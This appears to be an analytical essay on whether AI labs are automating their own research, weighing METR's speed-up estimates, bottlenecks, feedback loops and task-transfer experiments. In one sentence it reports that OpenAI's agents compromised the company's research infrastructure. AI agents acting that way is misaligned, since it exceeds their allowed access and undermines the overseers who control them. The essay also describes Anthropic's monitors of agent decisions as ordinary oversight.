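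Cotra calls the result very uncertain. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and people have overestimated their own gains from AI before.

A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with Amdahl's law. If even a tenth of researchers' work still goes at its old speed, the same project can go ten times faster only if the rest takes no time. In Anthropic's index, slightly less than a tenth of its research work falls below the level of collaboration, and Claude leads only about a quarter of the work. Unless working alongside Claude saves a huge amount of time, most of a tenfold gain would have to come from researchers doing more valuable work. If neither is true, the speed-up at Anthropic is less than double, or AI caused less of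 it than METR thinks.

Others had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

### Waiting for compute and for people

In AI labs, as in other companies, AI speeds up some steps of a job and leaves others as slow as before. An AI agent at an insurer can read a claim in a minute, but the claim still has to wait for a surveyor to visit the damaged kitchen. In a lab, the wait is often for compute. If an experiment used to take two days to program and three days to run, and AI cuts the programming to two hours, the total falls from five days to just over three. The researcher can start other experiments in the meantime, but those need processors too. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink.

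Human review of code is even more like the insurer's process, in which a handler still rereads every file. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that human review would become the bottleneck if people couldn't check code as quickly as Claude wrote it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has already become the bottleneck, and that Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

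Anthropic has responded by having AI do more of the checking. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chatbot site. Anthropic also monitors its agents. According to IT之家, one system examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further review, and people see only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

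An insurer could copy some of this, though a regulator may require a person to review every refusal. A lab can mostly set its own rules, so it can more easily remove people from the process, and it may do so too soon.

In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with many more restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it imposed further security rules on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but researchers shifted about 85% of that to other models. They switched to other experiments, though perhaps not the ones they most wanted to run, whereas an ordinary company that has to stop using an AI tool for security reasons may have no other use for it.

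METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement too, so outsiders can't tell how METR weighed compute against human review.

### Did both happen at the same time?

The evidence from the labs and from the broad economy covers periods that overlap well enough to compare. The speed-up METR reports at Anthropic covers October 2025 to October 2026. The executive surveys that found little effect on productivity date from the first months of that period, and Slok's comparison of company accounts, which found no payoff outside the tech sector, dates from the end of it.

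The measures are harder to compare, because one is a speed-up of 1.9 in benchmark scores and the other is a 1.8% rise in output per worker. Anthropic's index would rise faster if the company's models improved faster, even if it made no more money, and an insurer's AI agents could get better every month without affecting its profit margin.

Even so, in 2026 an AI lab does seem to have sped up its research with AI while most companies were getting weak returns from it. The case is fairly strong for Anthropic, where only the lowest of METR's estimates implies a negligible gain. At OpenAI, agents are clearly doing useful research work, but the company hasn't published how much faster its models are improving as a result. Google DeepMind's measurements had shown no significant speed-up by October, so its experience until then looked more like that of most companies.

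## Can research be automated before AI's general weaknesses are fixed?

Even if Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as it used to, people there still choose the projects and decide which results to believe. The company will have automated its research only when it no longer needs people to do this. This work may require the same abilities that AI agents lack when they work at an insurer, such as learning from corrections and keeping a long project on course. If so, AI won't fully take over research until it can also do most other office jobs.

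### Does research need more abilities than other jobs?

Erdil and Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that people misjudge research because they picture it as mostly abstract reasoning. To check this, they judged which of the 14 tasks that the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists need only language, logic or mathematics. Six tasks qualified, including writing journal articles, but preparing tissue samples and directing studies of disease did not. Only one of the six was among the five most important tasks.

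They then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research jobs in a similar way. They concluded that to fully replace researchers, an AI would need to operate ordinary software, coordinate with human teams, manage complex projects over long periods and handle physical equipment. An AI with those abilities could also do many routine jobs, so they expect automation to spread through much of the workforce before it takes over research.

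Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, though, because work such as testing sparse attention doesn't involve handling toxic materials or preparing tissue. Without the physical tasks, the argument rests on the need for coordination, computer use and long projects. AI researchers and claims handlers both need these, which suggests that AI research is about as hard to automate as other office work, not that it must be automated later.

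Critics also replied that where companies use AI first depends on more than whether it can do the job. Suppose an agent that can do both jobs costs $150 an hour to run. A company would save money by replacing a researcher who costs $400 an hour, but lose money by replacing a claims handler who costs $40. Ability also matters unusually much in research, since one outstanding researcher may achieve far more than an average colleague.

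The research group Forethought gives a stronger reply in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It defines parity as the point at which a lab would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. AIs could reach parity while still being much worse than people at learning new skills, because they would make up for it with numbers, speed and knowledge. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has the compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level models need about as much compute to run as today's. AI could then match a lab's research output without all the abilities of a good employee.

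But running more AI agents may not make up for every weakness they have. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that under the standard economic model of research, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If agents can't tell a promising idea from a hopeless one, a million of them may only give people more ideas to sort through.

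So far, partial automation has gone much further in AI labs than in most companies. Erdil and Barnett expect the reverse order for full automation. They could still be right about the last part of the research, where a lab may need nearly everything a good employee can do.

### The order of automation and its economic value

Erdil and Barnett also claim that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary jobs. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that public and private R&D contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from investment in things like machines and buildings. The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour, so an AI that could do any job would create far more value outside research than in it.

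This could all be true even if research is automated first. A lab might automate its own research in 2028, and most of the economic benefit might still come in the 2030s from agents that process claims and keep accounts.

Incentives link the two claims. Erdil and Barnett note that a company captures only part of the value of its R&D, because others can use the discoveries. They therefore expect labs to earn more by automating ordinary office tasks than by building specialised AI scientists. OpenAI, at least, seems to have other priorities. The economics writer Noah Smith's introduction to Naam (2026), *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reproduces a post saying that Noam Brown of OpenAI called AI that can do AI research the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell. This is second-hand, but it fits OpenAI's stated aim of having an automated researcher by March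 2028.

### Must AI learn from failures in real use?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his 2025 conversation with Cotra, discusses agents that book travel. Such an agent has to encounter real problems before it can learn to handle them, so its developers must wait for those problems to occur, and customers may not want to be the ones it practises on. Narayanan expects much of this learning to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks.

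Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* uses self-driving cars as its main example and contrasts them with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken decades because developers can't let them crash millions of times to find out what works.

Cotra answers that models might learn most of what they need from games, code, simulations and work inside the labs. After ten million attempts at video games, for example, a model might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. Cotra and Narayanan both treat this as an open question, and Narayanan says that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view.

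Even if Narayanan is right about travel agents, much of the limit seems not to apply to AI research, because a lab is a real organisation doing the real task. Forethought notes that a lab's staff can watch agents fail at research, find out why, and build tests or training exercises to correct the problem. Narayanan also says that agents work best where errors do little harm, which favours using them for many small experiments.

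The lab still has to wait for some lessons, such as those that come only from a full training run.

Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher, told Transformer that research depends on many skills that each take experience to learn, from designing experiments to coordinating dozens of projects. Much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. He imagines every worker at the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their job. He suspects that AI developers would first need months of recordings, that their first attempt to use them would fail, and that such delays would add up to years. Chipmaking is much more physical than writing training code, so the example exaggerates the difficulty for a lab that wants to automate only its software research.

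Forethought expects rapid progress but accepts part of Reed's point. It says reinforcement learning on one task still seems to improve performance on other tasks only to a limited extent. If that continues, a lab may have to record its researchers' screens or build training exercises for most parts of their work.

Cotra described a lab in which AI systems reach the level of team leaders, handle purchasing and move large sums of money, and Narayanan said that seeing this would substantially change his views. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI have published since then match only part of this description. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, but OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities.

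He would also have found it "super convincing" if a small team had built an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra suspects that agents' unreliability comes from a few missing abilities, mainly noticing their own errors and learning from little data. If a lab developed those abilities, agents might become reliable at many jobs without years of practice at each.

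She also worries that labs will put little effort into products such as personal assistants, because they will be much easier to build once AI has sped up research. A bad assistant would then be weak evidence about what the lab could do if it tried. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely, because he expects models to need the experience that products provide.

### Friction in the feedback loop

If better models speed up the research that produces still better models, progress could keep accelerating. Lambert expects this feedback loop to weaken considerably. He calls the result "lossy self-improvement" and thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

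Lambert expects agents to automate engineering and much of the routine tuning of models, but with steeply diminishing returns from adding more agents. In his example, a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working on different parts of a problem, but few people can keep 30 or 40 busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. An agent could take over assigning tasks, but he expects it to have the same trouble finding enough useful ones, partly because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

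People will also keep deciding who gets the compute. Lambert thinks a lab may let agents make local improvements that use less than $1 million of resources a day, but is unlikely to give them billions of dollars' worth for unsupervised experiments.

His view of the order of automation is close to Erdil and Barnett's. He allows that models might soon be able to replace most remote workers but not top AI researchers, because the researchers' work depends on intuition and managing complexity.

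Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger before progress could sustain itself without more outside resources. He credits a model from the Elasticity Institute, but the institute's own members give a much smaller shortfall in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They calculate that progress would sustain itself only if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and they think it has been rising. On those figures, the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

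The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and engineers have overestimated this before. Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration, but that reason now looks weaker because METR has reported a probable doubling at Anthropic.

Some limits on progress would remain even if AIs were excellent researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that progress can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time from one generation of models to the next shrinks rapidly towards zero. A lab that needs three months to train each generation is far from meeting that condition.

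These arguments are about how fast AI would improve, which is different from whether it can do all of the research. Even if the feedback loop in which AI improves AI were too weak to sustain itself, AI could still replace human researchers, because labs also improve their models by buying more compute.

### When do the last human tasks set the pace?

Chan and colleagues count hard-to-automate tasks among the main obstacles to runaway progress. They think automation could overcome this obstacle if it advanced quickly enough, but their evidence is a theoretical model that also assumes rapid automation of hardware research. They say nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest.

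Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and only people can do 20% of its research tasks. All 100 can move to those tasks, which then get five times as much labor. If agents do everything else in unlimited amounts, the lab can do at most as much research as 500 people could without AI. If only 10% of the tasks require people, that limit rises to 1,000.

This assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. Tadepalli gives a more general formula:

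ceiling = L / h^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of researchers, h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ measures how easily more work on one task can substitute for work on another. A σ of 0 means no substitution is possible, as in the example. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, taken from a model of the whole economy.

| Share only people can do | Ceiling for 100 researchers if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
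|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 590 |
| 20% | 500 | 6,200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 37,000 |

The ceilings differ enormously, and nobody has a good measurement of σ for AI research.

A rising ceiling doesn't guarantee faster progress, because research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating only if the ceiling more than doubles each time the total research done doubles. Suppose σ = 0 again and one doubling of research reduces the human share from 20% to 12%. The ceiling rises from 500 to about 830, which is less than double, so the remaining human tasks eventually slow progress even though there are fewer of them. If the share had fallen to 8%, the ceiling would have reached 1,250 and people would not have been the limit.

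With σ at 0.61, the human share has to shrink by only about 24% per doubling. Tadepalli estimates that it shrinks by about 60%. The human share fell fast enough in 85% of his simulations, which vary the uncertain inputs. A more common obstacle was slow growth in how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training.

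The estimate is least convincing on the point that matters most to the sceptics. Nobody has published a complete list of research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli infers the human share from METR's time horizons. He assumes that an AI model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. A researcher may need only ten minutes to decide whether a surprising result is real, so the estimate treats that decision as automated from the moment AI's time horizon passed ten minutes.

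If people still had to make judgements of this kind, and these made up 5% of the work, research effort could reach at most 20 times that of the human workforce when σ = 0, however good AI became at everything else. A lab could therefore speed up a great deal long before it had automated the whole job.

Cunningham and colleagues explain that progress is similarly limited if AI improves only part of the technology. If half the cost of training a model comes from a method that agents can't improve, agents can at most halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts to stall unless AI starts to help with the other half too. They suggest that AI may help most where results are easy to check, such as running models more efficiently, and less with new model designs, which include sparse attention.

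### Could automated researchers fix the weaknesses?

A lab could direct its agents to work on the models' weaknesses, which most of these arguments take as given. If the agents found a way to make models learn on the job or notice their own errors, years of failure at insurers would be weak evidence of what the next model could do.

Forethought describes how research might be automated before AI's general weaknesses are fixed. Today's models need huge amounts of data, so training one for every job in the economy would take years. Automated researchers could instead look for a better learning algorithm, the procedure by which a model learns from examples. AlphaZero learned both chess and Go with the same algorithm, even though a network trained on chess is bad at Go. The Transformer design, made for text, also works for sound and images. To learn claims handling, for example, an algorithm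 that learned as efficiently as people do would need only as many examples as a new employee sees. Forethought thinks AI companies could collect such data in a few months.

People show that such learning is possible. Transformer notes that a teenager needs something like 20 hours of practice to learn to drive.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI research could be automated well before other work. They separate the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that make AI useful across the economy. In their model, only the narrow abilities feed back into better algorithms, so AI research could accelerate while agents at an insurer hardly improved. They admit that this is a strong simplification and think a more realistic version would also include rapid progress in mathematics, coding and other work that is easy to check.

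Forethought's plan requires agents to make a major discovery while they still have the weaknesses that the discovery would fix. Patel finds this implausible, as he does for continual learning in general. Lambert expects agents to be very good at small improvements but doubts that these will add up to a new kind of AI. Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worst at inventing new paradigms. Agents failed to invent a good new training method in Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which supports these doubts, though newer models may do better.

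The agents would also need a way to tell whether they were succeeding. Cotra told Narayanan in 2025 that she had looked for a good test of how efficiently models learn and found none. It is hard to confirm that a model is learning something new, because the material may have been in its training data. Narayanan suggested teaching a model an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook. Cotra knew of a similar study but found it unsatisfying, because the model didn't have to become fluent. Without a reliable test, a lab can't use trial and error to find ways to make models learn better.

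Forethought raises another difficulty, which it calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If agents invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it, and they might be worse at research with the new method than with the old one. They could write their own training material, but that would take time and compute. Forethought expects the tax to slow progress but not stop it.

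### Do gains on checkable work carry over?

Labs can train models most easily on work that a program can score, so it matters a great deal whether training on mathematics and code also improves a model's judgement about new ideas, odd results and what to study next.

The early signs in 2025 were mixed. Narayanan used to test new models by playing rock-paper-scissors with them in a chat and letting the model go first. He won every time, and one model praised his skill at predicting its moves. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason step by step, noticed that he was choosing moves to beat it but still got confused about taking turns. He also told Cotra that reasoning models seemed to be making AI's abilities more uneven, because they improved most in subjects with clear answers. The test and the models are old, but they show that a model can get better at mathematics and still misunderstand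 a simple situation.

A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a small language model with four billion weights, using the same reinforcement learning method and 5,000 prompts for each. Some copies practised on competition mathematics and others on open-ended conversation. Either a program scored the final answer by comparing it with the correct one, or a reward model, an AI judge trained on people's preferences, provided the score.

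They then tested every copy on both kinds of work. The conversation test measures how often an AI judge prefers a copy's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for answer length.

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, AI judge | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, AI judge | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

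Training on checked mathematics improved conversation a lot, but less than training on conversation did. The gain was 45% as large on one conversation test and 71% as large on a second. More checkable data didn't seem to close the gap. A similar model from another group, trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers, scored 30.3 on the first test, almost the same as the model trained on mathematics.

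Skills carried over much better from conversation to mathematics than the other way around. The copy that practised conversation never saw a correct answer during training, yet it nearly matched the mathematics copy on ordinary mathematics problems. It fell behind only on the hardest competition problems, where it scored 11.7% and the mathematics copy scored 14.3%.

Yin and colleagues worked with models far smaller than those the labs use. The untrained model was also very bad at conversation, so some of its improvement may have come from learning to give orderly answers. And writing a chat reply that a judge rates highly is much easier than choosing a research project. Even so, the results count against the hope that enough practice on checkable problems will make models good at everything else.

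Leading models have improved on hard-to-check work too. METR's staff now rate the best ones as borderline on open-ended tasks that models clearly failed a year earlier. This improvement may be a side effect of training on code and mathematics, or the labs may have trained the models directly on open-ended work. As Cotra points out, outsiders can't measure how much skill transfers from one kind of work to another without knowing what a model was trained on.

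If skills still transfer only partially to the parts of research that are hard to check, a lab will have to train models on those parts directly, with a judge to score their attempts. Judges of chat replies are fairly easy to make, because most people can say which of two answers they prefer. To train a judge of research projects, the lab would need many past decisions and a good idea of how the alternatives would have turned out. The lab's records supply some of this information, but it usually tried only one option for its largest decisions.

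If a lab learned to train models to judge well from messy records, it could sell an insurer the method as well as the model. Solving the hardest part of research might therefore also remove one obstacle to automating insurance claims.
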